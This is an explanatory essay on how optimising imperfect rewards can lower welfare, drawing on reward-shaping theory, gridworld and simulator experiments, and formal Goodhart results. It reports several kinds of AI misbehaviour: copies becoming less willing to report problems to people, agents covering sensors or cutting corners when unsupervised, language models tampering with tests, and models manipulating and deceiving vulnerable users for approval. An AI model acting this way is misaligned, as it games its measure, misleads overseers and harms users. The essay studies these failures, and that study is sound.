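A shared total can be useful without measuring welfare. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a language model to work as a team of up to nine copies, all rewarded for the team's combined result on its tasks. The reward gave no weight to the welfare of anyone outside the team. Working as a team raised the model's score on a test of mathematical proofs from 23.8% for a single copy to 39.0%. The training didn't make the model uniformly more cooperative in separate tests. In two of three scenarios about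 human oversight, the copies also became less likely to report problems to people as training went on. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because nothing in the reward encouraged such reports.

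## How agents raise a counted outcome without raising welfare

In a one-shot trolley problem, an agent has almost no way to raise the counted outcome without raising welfare, because it makes one decision about who gets hit and then the episode ends. An agent that acts for weeks in an open environment can create new occasions for whatever its reward counts, so we can learn little about it from good results on trolley problems.

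### Rewarding events and rewarding states

A designer can reward an event, such as a rescue, or a state, such as people being safe. The two rewards mostly favor the same actions if the agent can only respond to emergencies, but they favor different actions once it can also cause emergencies.

Suppose an agent works beside a bridge for ten steps and earns 1 for each person it pulls out of the river. Pulling someone out takes one step, and so does pushing someone in. One person is already in the water. The agent can rescue them on step 1, push them back in on step 2, rescue them again on step 3 and so on, earning 5 for five rescues with four pushes in between. The designer expected one rescue and nine steps of waiting, which would earn 1. On step 10 the agent has no time for another rescue, so it earns the same whether it waits or pushes the person back in and leaves them there.

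Now suppose each spell in the water carries a 5% risk of drowning. If someone drowns, the agent loses one rescue but can continue with the other people on the bridge.

| | Rescue once, then wait | Rescue and push in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Rescues if nobody drowns | 1 | 5 |
| Expected rescues with the 5% risk | 0.95 | 4.75 |
| Expected drownings | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Expected reward if each push costs 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

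The second policy earns five times as much and causes an extra 0.2 deaths on average. If only one person were available, that person's chance of drowning would rise from 5% to about 23%.

Penalising deaths helps only if the penalty is large enough. Each extra push and rescue earns the agent 0.95 on average and causes 0.05 deaths, so the agent keeps pushing unless the penalty for each death exceeds 19. Even with a penalty of 10, which a designer might think severe, the agent would still gain 0.45 from each extra push and rescue.

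Subtracting 1 from the reward for each push removes the gain from pushing. A push followed by a successful rescue then has a net reward of 0, and a push followed by a drowning has a net reward of -1. The best policy is to rescue once and wait.

The penalty has to apply however the person ended up in the water, or the agent could loosen the railing and let people fall. If every fall subtracts 1 and every rescue adds 1, the total reward is the number of people safe at the end minus the number safe at the start. Preventing a fall is then worth at least as much as a rescue. Under the original reward function, the agent would have lost most of its reward by mending the railing, so it had a reason to leave the railing broken, just as the heating agent paid by its tenants had a reason to let the building get cold first.

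### Shaping rewards with a potential

The charge for falls is related to a result about reward shaping, in which a designer adds extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. (This is the computer scientist Andrew Ng, not the welfare economist.) The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives this extra reward:

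F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding F never changes which policies are best. To see why, add up the extra rewards along any path that starts in state s₀, with γ below 1:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential except the first cancels, and the first doesn't depend on what the agent does. If γ is 1, the potential also has to be zero at the end of the task.

For the bridge, suppose the designer's real aim is to have nobody in the water, so the agent loses 1 for every step that ends with someone in it. The designer adds a bonus of 3 per rescue as a hint. Ignoring drownings, the totals are:

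| Reward | Rescue once, then wait | Rescue and push in turn |
|---|---|---|
| State reward alone | 0 | −4 |
| With a bonus of 3 per rescue | 3 | 11 |
| With the bonus and a charge of 3 per fall | 3 | −1 |

The bonus alone reverses the ranking. Adding the charge restores both the ranking and the original gap of 4 points. The bonus and the charge together form a potential-based reward, with Φ equal to −3 times the number of people in the water.

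Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the 1999 paper, describes an unintended example. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm were training an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned a reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

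*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the analysis to all reward changes that do not change which policies are best.

Under the theorem, adding a potential to the agent's basic reward doesn't change which policy is best, even if the potential is badly chosen. This also means that a potential can't fix a bad basic reward. If the agent gets 1 per rescue, its best policy is still to push people in and rescue them. The designer has to start with a basic reward for the right state.

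### Rescue tasks in published experiments

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a simulation much like the bridge example. An agent delivers a package across a narrow bridge, people sometimes fall into the river, and the agent can knock them in by colliding with them. Dargasz predicted that rewarding each rescue would probably teach the agent to push people in, so she avoided that reward and did not test the prediction.

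Dargasz's agent instead earned a reward only when the river went from having people in it to having none. This removes the incentive to push in a second person before rescuing the first, because doing so delays the reward. But the reward is still for an event, so an agent in full control could earn it repeatedly by emptying the river, pushing someone in and emptying it again. The design gives the agent less opportunity to do this, since the part trained to rescue people is meant to take over only when somebody needs rescuing.

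She also found that the point at which a reward counts a person as endangered matters. Her reward penalised the agent for pushing somebody off the bridge, but the simulated judge who gave the agent moral feedback wanted it to stay off the bridge whenever anybody else was on it. The agent could therefore avoid the penalty while taking risks that the judge rejected.

Two other environments reward rescues but seem to offer no way of putting people back in danger. In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), a car rescues elderly people with dementia from traffic by driving through their positions. Only the label makes this a rescue, since the same manoeuvre counts as hitting a cat in a companion task.

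The other is a burning building described in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024). The agent has 75 steps and earns 10 for each of seven people it saves and 1 for each step on which it uses a fire extinguisher. Saving everyone earns 70. If the agent could spray on every step, it would earn 75 for doing so, and it would abandon anyone whose rescue took more than ten steps away from spraying. The reward counts an activity, using the extinguisher, when the designer presumably wants less fire.

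### Gridworlds built to show the failure

Some researchers have deliberately built small environments with loopholes to see whether agents find them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, came close to the pattern of rescuing and pushing back. They wanted agents to avoid unnecessary side effects, so they subtracted a penalty from the reward:

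reward − β × (distance between the current state and a baseline state)

Here β is the weight on the penalty. One natural baseline is how things would have been if the agent had done nothing since the start.

In one environment, a vase rides on a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and a penalty for side effects. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a side effect, and the penalty continues as long as the vase is intact. With several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the 50 points, and put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. They tried eight values of β, the weight on the penalty, from 0.1 to 300, and offsetting happened even with the best one.

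Rewarding the rescue was not enough on its own to make the agent put the vase back, since without any penalty the agent scored 0.98 out of 1 for doing what the designers wanted. But the agent kept its 50 points after undoing the rescue, so offsetting did not reduce its reward. An agent rewarded for every step on which the vase was intact would have lost reward by putting it back. Krakovna and colleagues removed the problem by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, so that the agent was penalized for each change only once.

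Rewarding the wrong state can be just as bad. In a second environment, the belt carries sushi to a hungry person. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, some versions of the penalty taught the agent to take the sushi off the belt before the person could eat it, because eating it is irreversible. This prevented a gain in welfare.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested two standard learning algorithms in a set of grid environments, each with a hidden score for what the designer really wanted. In a boat race, the agent earned 3 each time it entered an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. Both algorithms learned to move back and forth over an arrow, which earned as much as sailing around the track. Leike and colleagues point out that this reward is not potential-based. A penalty of 3 for backing off an arrow would cancel the reward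 for moving back and forth while still rewarding progress around the track.

Rewarding an agent for a state of the world doesn't prevent cheating if the agent can control the sensor that measures that state. AI Safety Gridworlds demonstrates this with a simulated garden in which the agent earned a reward at every step for each tomato that looked watered. Each tomato had a 3% chance per step of drying out. Both algorithms tested learned to stand in a cell that put a bucket over the agent's head, which made every tomato look watered. Similarly, an agent rewarded for keeping people out of a river could cover the camera that counts people in the water.

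A count of harms can also fall because harms go unrecorded. In another of these environments, the agent lost 30 points for taking a shortcut if a supervisor was present, and no points otherwise. Both algorithms took the shortcut when the supervisor was away. Similarly, an agent penalised for hospital admissions has a reason to keep sick tenants away from the hospital.

Leike and colleagues expected these failures, since neither algorithm can infer what the designer meant. The experiments are good evidence that ordinary learning algorithms find simple loopholes, but they can't show how common loopholes are in rewards that people write for real use.

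### Pandemic policy

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used more realistic simulators from other research, though they still wrote the faulty rewards on purpose. They tested nine proxy rewards across four environments and trained agents of different sizes with each proxy. With five of the nine, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly.

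In the pandemic simulator, based on data from Austin, Texas, the agent decides each day whether to tighten, relax or keep restrictions on social contact, which have five levels. Its proxy combines infections, which represent health, with the severity of restrictions, which represents the economy. The true objective also includes the political damage restrictions cause. Larger agents scored better on the proxy and worse on the true objective because they tightened restrictions early, before the public could see much illness.

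The larger agents probably didn't lower anyone's welfare. They kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, so people were healthier and spent less time under strict rules. Pan and colleagues worry that early restrictions could provoke unrest, which would matter to a utilitarian if it happened, but political damage doesn't necessarily lower welfare.

The harm to welfare was clearer in a later experiment with the same simulator. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compared agents trained on a proxy with a "base policy", which for the pandemic imitated a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments had used. The proxy again left out political cost. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), optimising it leads to a strict lockdown even when infection rates are low, which would impose losses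 on people for little benefit to their health.

The table gives the true reward for this and three other environments. Higher values are better. The units differ between rows, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Proxy | True objective | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Trained on true objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Health and economy | The same plus political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
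| Glucose | Mainly cost of treatment | Patient's health risk | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Traffic | Average speed | Commuting time | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Tomato garden | Tomatoes that look watered | Tomatoes actually watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

In every row, training on the proxy produced a worse result than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues chose their training settings partly to produce this outcome, because they wanted to test ways of preventing it. In each environment, the proxy and the true objective were positively correlated under the base policy, so a designer who checked the proxy against ordinary behaviour would have found nothing obviously wrong.

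The traffic result shows that an average can rise while a few people lose a lot. The agent controls cars that join a highway from a side road, and its reward rises with the average speed of all cars. Pan and colleagues found that small agents merged, which slowed the traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped on the side road and never merged. Suppose that twenty cars travel at 20 metres per second, and that stopping one lets the other nineteen travel at 22. The average speed rises to 20.9. The stopped car counts as zero in that average however long it waits, but its passengers' journey keeps getting longer.

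### Insulin and the choice of a true objective

The glucose environment simulates a patient with type 1 diabetes, using a version of a simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The agent reads the patient's blood sugar every five minutes and decides how much insulin to give. Laidlaw and colleagues' proxy put most weight on saving money, while their true objective was a standard measure of health risk. The agent trained on the proxy left the patient with a risk score more than eight times as high as under the base policy, which imitated a conventional automatic controller.

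Pan and colleagues had set up the same problem in reverse, with health risk as the proxy and expected cost as the true objective. They took the point of view of a patient who can't easily afford treatment. Larger agents reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure.

The researchers priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit saves as much money as about 4,200 units of insulin cost. The larger agents must have used more extra insulin than that for every visit they prevented. Whether the patient was worse off depends on how much avoiding the episode is worth beyond the hospital bill, since the episode may be frightening and dangerous. On a utilitarian view, health risk and cost are each only part of the patient's welfare. A "drop in true reward"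 in these studies is therefore a drop in whatever the researchers chose as the true objective, and someone interested in welfare has to judge that choice too.

Leaving something out of the reward, or giving it too little weight, was sometimes harmless. In the pandemic simulator, underweighting health did not reduce the true reward. In the video game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for keeping its plane in the air while shooting as little as possible, and this mostly raised the game score too. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

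### An agent rewarded for patients' survival

Survival seems much harder to game, and researchers have used it as a reward with real patients' records. Komorowski and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician*, trained an agent to choose treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours it recommended a dose of intravenous fluids and a dose of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. It learned from about 17,000 intensive-care admissions and received +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. In a separate set of records, death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors gave doses close to those the agent recommended.

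This reward counts each patient only once, so the agent gains nothing by making patients ill and curing them again. But like other simple counts, it doesn't measure how well the survivors recover.

The main doubt is whether the agent would have saved anybody. It never treated a patient, so the researchers estimated its results from cases in which doctors happened to act as it would have. Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, used sepsis to show how fragile such estimates are. Few patients receive a whole course of treatment that matches a new policy, so the estimate can depend on a handful of people. Doctors also give the highest doses of vasopressors to the sickest patients, many of whom die. If the records don't fully show how sick those patients were, the agent may learn that high doses kill. Jeter and colleagues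 (2019) examined the agent's advice for individual patients and disputed that it had learned the best treatment.

A high estimated survival rate may come from the method of estimation, without any patient being more likely to live. This does not show that the agent's advice was harmful. Only a trial in which some patients receive the recommended treatment could show whether the advice improves survival.

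### Language models and users' approval

Most reports of reward hacking by language models in 2025 concerned programming, where models tampered with the tests that scored their code. There is less evidence about rewards meant to reflect people's welfare, and it comes mainly from cases where the reward was users' approval. Examples are the shopping chatbots that claimed a television had 8K resolution and the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

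In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained language models on positive feedback from simulated users, including some who came for something like therapy. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this won better feedback, and in some conversations they encouraged harmful behaviour that the user wanted to hear defended.

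The researchers designed some of the simulated users to be easy to manipulate, so this is another environment built to allow the failure. But when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned on their own to recognise and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of a hundred users would find, on average, only two who were being harmed, and those two would have given the model good ratings.

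## Why optimising an incomplete measure can lower welfare

Most of the failures so far came from environments that researchers had built to allow them. Mathematical models can help us tell whether the failures were specific to those environments or should be expected from any reward that captures welfare imperfectly.

### Rewards that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about L attributes of the world and an agent whose reward covers only some of them. They assume that:

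- welfare rises with every attribute;
- all the attributes compete for limited resources, so once nothing is left over, the agent can raise one only by lowering another;
- each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall;
- the reward rises with every attribute it includes and ignores the rest;
- the agent keeps going until its reward is as high as possible.

The first theorem is that if the agent settles into a final state, every attribute the reward omits will be at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above that minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the reward includes, and score higher, so it would not have settled.

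Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, but reward the agent only for the first two. Welfare is the sum of all four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose also that no attribute can fall below 0. The table shows what the agent does from two starting points.

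| | Each rewarded attribute | Each omitted attribute | Reward | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good start | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Final state | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Poor start | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Spare resources used up | 6.8 | 2 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| Final state | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

From the good start, which already uses the whole budget, the agent can only do harm. From the poor start, it does a lot of good before it does any harm. Gaining the last 0.6 points of reward lowers welfare by 3.4 points, but the website still ends up better than it began.

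Welfare in this example can't fall very far because of the floor at 0. The second theorem concerns unlimited losses. It requires that any large enough change to the world be either impossible or very bad, which tends to be true when attributes have diminishing returns or rising costs. Welfare then ends up below any given level, but only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

For example, suppose there are two attributes, raising either one to level x uses 2ˣ units of resources, and 64 units are available. Both can be at 5, for a total welfare of 10. If the reward includes only one attribute, the agent can raise it to 5.98 by lowering the other to 0. The agent will even lower the other to −100 to gain only another 0.02, and welfare falls to −94. Taken literally, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's website example doesn't meet the conditions of the second theorem, although they say it does.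 Its resource use depends on the squares of the attributes, so pushing an attribute below 0 uses up resources instead of freeing them.

For a fixed group of people, welfare probably has a lower bound, since there are limits to how long and how badly anyone can suffer, but that bound is too low to be very reassuring. The assumption that everything competes for resources is more doubtful. A heating agent can take heat from Ann to warm Ben, but it can't get more heat by damaging the tenants' friendships.

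The theorems apply best to money and counted outcomes, because these measures leave out whole parts of welfare (and sometimes whole people). The health benefits that the EPA stopped pricing are one omitted attribute. The agency still counts industry's costs, and lowering those costs trades off directly against clean air.

### Means scored as ends

A reward can include everything that matters and still fail because it also rewards the steps towards those things. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses this problem in a three-state environment, which we can apply to boiler repairs.

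An ordinary week in the building is worth 0. A week of repairs is worth −1 because it leaves the tenants cold. The week after the repairs end is worth 20, because the repaired boiler survives a cold snap. An average of 15 ordinary weeks then pass before the agent can start new repairs. The agent can prolong the repairs for as long as it likes. If they last one week, the full cycle takes 17 weeks on average and is worth 19, or about 1.1 per week.

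Now suppose the reward mistakenly gives a week of repairs 2 points instead of −1. The full cycle earns the agent 22 points, or 1.3 per week, while endless repairs earn it 2 per week, so the agent never finishes the repairs. A 3-point error, small next to the 20 points for the goal, therefore leaves the tenants with −1 every week, the worst average possible in this environment.

Marklund and colleagues show that a common way of learning rewards from choices produces this kind of error. Tenants may vote for repairs because they expect a warm winter, but the method treats their votes as a sign that they enjoy the repairs. If people compare only single steps from the same starting point, the learned reward reflects how promising each state is, instead of how good it is to be in. Longer comparisons produce a mixture of the two.

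Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. An agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

The proof covers only the three-state environment. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever the best states are hard to revisit and some useful but unpleasant state is easy to repeat. In their hypothetical example, an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder might keep getting patients to resist their compulsions for a minute, without ever building up to the longer periods that would cure them.

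This mechanism mainly affects rewards learned from choices and comparisons, because people choose many things only for what they lead to. A sensor that measured pleasure accurately would avoid the error, because it would register the tenants' discomfort from the cold during the repairs.

### Rare but very large errors

Other measures leave nothing out but are sometimes badly wrong. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* models a measure as the true goal plus a random error. The result of picking only the highest-scoring options depends on how common extreme errors are:

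| Distribution of the errors | True value of the chosen options as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|
| Normal (extreme errors very rare) | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Power law (extreme errors fairly common) | Rises, then falls back to that of an average option |

The last two rows assume that the true value has an upper limit. If excellent options are more common than extreme errors, the measure stays reliable.

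To see why power-law errors are so harmful, suppose that true values run from 0 to 1 and we look only at options that score above 10. A worthless option needs an error of more than 10 to qualify, while a perfect one needs an error of more than 9. With power-law errors, the errors that exceed a threshold tend to exceed it by more when the threshold is higher. For one typical power law, the worthless options in this group score 16.7 on average and the perfect ones 16.0, so within the group a higher score tends to indicate a lower true value.

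A measure can do very well in ordinary tests and still fail when an agent optimises it. When errors are heavy-tailed, the paper's rule of thumb is that a measure with a 0.9 correlation with the goal should not be used to select a group smaller than the top 49% of options. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. For comparison, the correlation between people's facial expressions and their reported emotions was about 0.3.

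The errors discussed so far are unrelated to the true value. If extreme errors are most common among the worst options, stricter selection can make the result worse without limit, even if the errors average zero at every level of true value.

The paper also simulates a recommender system whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best version scored 56,539 on the true goal, while the version that scored highest on the measure got 986 on the true goal.

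An agent is most likely to exploit errors in pleasantness predictors and reward models, because it can search a huge number of inputs for one that the model overrates. A designer can use a test set to estimate the size of ordinary errors, but the test set may not contain any extreme ones.

### Why welfare rises and then falls

From the poor start, the website's welfare rose until the spare resources ran out, then fell. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern geometrically. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides.

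Suppose a care robot has 6 hours a day for cleaning and conversation. It earns 2 points for an hour of cleaning and 1 for an hour of conversation, but the residents' welfare depends only on conversation. If the robot starts idle, it can raise its reward fastest by adding 2 hours of cleaning for every hour of conversation. When its day is full, it cleans for 4 hours and talks for 2. After that it can gain only by replacing conversation with cleaning, so it ends up cleaning for all 6 hours. Its reward goes from 0 to 10 to 12, while welfare goes from 0 to 2 and back to 0.

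The directions that most increase the reward and the residents' welfare are about 63° apart. Because this angle is below 90°, welfare improves at first. Once training reaches one of the flat sides, it has to continue along that side, which may lower welfare.

Karwowski and colleagues trained agents in many small, randomly generated environments, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the environments and the rewards, so we can't use it to estimate the risk for a real system.

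The geometric account is most useful for measures that include the right components with the wrong weights. Examples include income weights and the weights on deaths, hospital admissions and nights of shivering. In both cases, a designer may be able to say roughly how far off the weights could be.

### Can a proxy be completely safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy "unhackable" if a policy that scores higher on the proxy never scores lower on the true reward. They prove that if the agent may use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score.

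A proxy that never ranks a worse plan above a better one can still misrank gambles. Suppose three heating plans have true welfare of 0, 1 and 2, and the proxy gives one point to the best plan and none to the others. A gamble with a 40% chance of the best plan and a 60% chance of the worst averages 0.4 on the proxy, while the middle plan scores 0. An agent maximising the proxy would therefore choose the gamble over the middle plan, even though the gamble's expected welfare is 0.8 and the middle plan's is 1.

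If the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, although it may be hard to find. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. If the robot only chooses which rooms to clean, a proxy that counts just the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts just the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more.

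Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict, because a hackable proxy may never cause any harm. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies wrongly, even if the error is tiny and no training run would ever find those policies. It also counts as hackable if it gives a low score to a very good policy, which is a missed opportunity and not a danger. Their example is that a robot learning to wash dishes probably won't solve climate change in the process.

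The theorem applies to every imperfect measure of welfare, so it doesn't help much in choosing between measures. It is most instructive for simple counts, such as hospital admissions, which treat many different outcomes as equal. The problem with this becomes apparent when the agent can gamble.

### How imperfect measures can still be useful

Optimising an incomplete reward can raise welfare before lowering it, but a designer can't always count on an early gain. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) considers rewards that mix true acceptability with an irrelevant feature, and describes a case in which RLHF produces fewer acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive in training. Suppose 80% of people accept a short answer and 60% accept a long one, and the reward is 0.7 times this share plus 0.3 times a length score of 0 for the short answer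 and 1 for the long one. The long answer scores 0.72 and the short one 0.56, so training favours the long answer and lowers acceptance from the start.

Some scoring errors, however, do little harm, and some can even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a wrong score for an answer the model almost never gives has little effect, although this guarantee weakens quickly as training continues. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can help if the model gives that answer often, because training might otherwise get stuck on it for a long time. To use this, the designer has to know which answers the model tends to give before training. The proofs cover a simplified model with a single question. In experiments with real language models, measures of scoring accuracy that allowed for harmless errors usually predicted the result of training better than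 ordinary accuracy did.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a designer who keeps changing the reward can do much better than one who keeps it fixed. At each point, the reward should include the attributes for which a little more of the shared resource would raise welfare most. If the website's attributes stand at 8, 4, 4 and 2, the reward should include the lowest one, because raising it from 2 to 3 lowers the highest by only 0.3, so welfare rises by about 0.7. The designer must know which attributes matter most at the moment and react before the agent has changed the attributes much. The agent also mustn't waste resources. Without that assumption, the only strategy safe in the worst case is to switch the agent off immediately.

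The designer could also forbid the agent to change anything that the reward leaves out. From the poor start, welfare would then rise to 17.6 and stay there. But enforcing the rule requires knowing what the reward leaves out, or finding a general measure of side effects that works better than the one that led an agent to put a vase back on its conveyor belt.

Karwowski and colleagues give a rule for when to stop training, which requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of change in the policy falls below the length of the proxy's reward vector times the sine of that limit. For the care robot, this threshold is 2.24 × 0.89, or about 2.0. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit until the robot's day is full and 0.71 afterwards, so training stops when the day fills, which is the best point, with 2 hours of conversation.

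In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the true angle is larger than the designer thinks, the guarantee no longer holds. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle by comparing the proxy with a slower and more accurate method, such as expert judgment, but the experts would first have to agree on what welfare is.

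Developers often penalise a model for moving away from a trusted original policy. With the usual penalty, the new probability of an action is proportional to its old probability times e^(λr), where r is the action's reward and λ is how hard the developer optimises. Suppose the trusted policy takes an extreme action once in a million times, and every other action has a reward of 0. If λr is 5 for the extreme action, its probability rises to about 1 in 7,000. If λr is 14, it becomes more likely than not. For the penalty to work, the trusted policy must actually be safe, and λ must be low enough for the largest error in the reward. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the developer may have no idea how large that error is.

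A designer who is unsure which measure is right can train the agent to do well on all the plausible ones. Suppose one plan scores 10 on predicted pleasantness and 2 on satisfaction, while another scores 6 on both. The plans have the same average, but the second has the better worst case. Choosing it protects against a wrong measure, and a utilitarian can accept this because it doesn't give priority to the worst-off person. Karwowski and colleagues derive a training objective that maximises the worst case over all rewards within a given angle of the proxy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead proposes a method intended to weaken training updates wherever the reward is likely to be wrong.

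These methods work only if the designer's list of measures includes one that is close to actual welfare, or if the designer can tell where the reward is unreliable. If every measure on the list gives a sedated tenant a high score, the agent will still sedate the tenants.

### A theorem about catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach the most pessimistic conclusion of all. Their theorem has these conditions:

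- The reward depends only on outcomes and not on how the agent brings them about.
- The designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent is so capable that it finds the best policy for that reward.
- Knowing how good one outcome is tells us nothing about any other outcome, or about which outcomes the agent can reach.

They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two values. The higher value is what an untrained agent would achieve, which is usually useless but harmless. The lower is what a very capable agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary reward.

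A follow-up paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), sets the higher value to welfare if nobody deployed the agent, and the lower value to welfare in a world arranged without any regard to what people want. If these are 20 and 0 for the website, the final welfare of 14.1 is 29% of the way from the higher value to the lower. Comparing welfare with what it would be without the agent separates agents that do harm from agents that merely do less good than they could, which the definition of hacking doesn't do.

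The theorem says how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

information ≥ D / p

Here D grows as good outcomes become rarer, and p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome it aimed for. The designer has to identify a good outcome in the reward, plus about 1/p alternatives because the agent may be unable to reach the first. Marklund and colleagues conclude that for a capable enough agent in a complex environment, the amount of information required is impossibly large, and nearly any fixed reward leads to catastrophe.

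Whether the requirement is impossibly large depends on the numbers. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary reward leads to about 0.01, and p is one in a billion. The formula then requires about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which a developer could easily supply. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if good outcomes are far rarer than this. Marklund and colleagues consider such a case, in which an agent maintains a company's software. Describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the reward might have to cover billions of outcomes.

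A utilitarian reward meets the first condition, since it scores only outcomes. It also meets the second if the designer never revises it. The last condition fits welfare badly. People dislike agony in practically every possible world, so a designer who learns about a few outcomes can infer a lot about the rest. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that all have the same value, but they still assume that we can learn nothing about one group from another.

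The theorem also doesn't cover agents of modest ability. A heating agent that controls forty valves can do real harm, but it can't make large changes to the world. Many current AI systems stop learning before deployment and don't explicitly maximise a reward afterwards. Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when such systems are safe.

Their paper also contains a more hopeful theorem, called Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can provide, some combination of a reward and a limit on how hard the agent optimises it leads to a better outcome than an untrained agent would produce. The proof doesn't include a method for finding either one. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a designer could update the reward while the agent is in use instead of relying on such limits, but they haven't yet worked out when that would prevent a catastrophe.

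## Well-being indices in public policy

Governments had to measure welfare long before anyone tried to train an AI agent on it. Some combine several indicators into an index, while others ask people a single question about their lives. Either method produces a number that an agent could maximise, and critics have spent decades working out what some of these numbers imply.

### The Human Development Index

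The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published the Human Development Index, or HDI, since 1990. It combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give this formula:

HDI = (health index × education index × income index)^(1/3)

UNDP rescales each indicator to run from 0 to 1 between two fixed "goalposts":

index = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

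| Indicator | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years |
| Schooling a child can expect | 0 years | 18 years |
| Average schooling of adults | 0 years | 15 years |
| Income per person, adjusted for local prices | $100 | $75,000 |

The minimum for life expectancy is 20 years because no country fell below that in the twentieth century. Eighteen years of schooling takes a student to a master's degree in most countries. The education index is the average of the two schooling indices. UNDP uses the logarithm of income because, it argues, each extra dollar does less than the last to expand what people can do. In 2023 Benin had a life expectancy of 60.8 years and an income per person of $3,806. Its health, education and income indices were 0.628, 0.396 and 0.550, so its HDI was 0.515.

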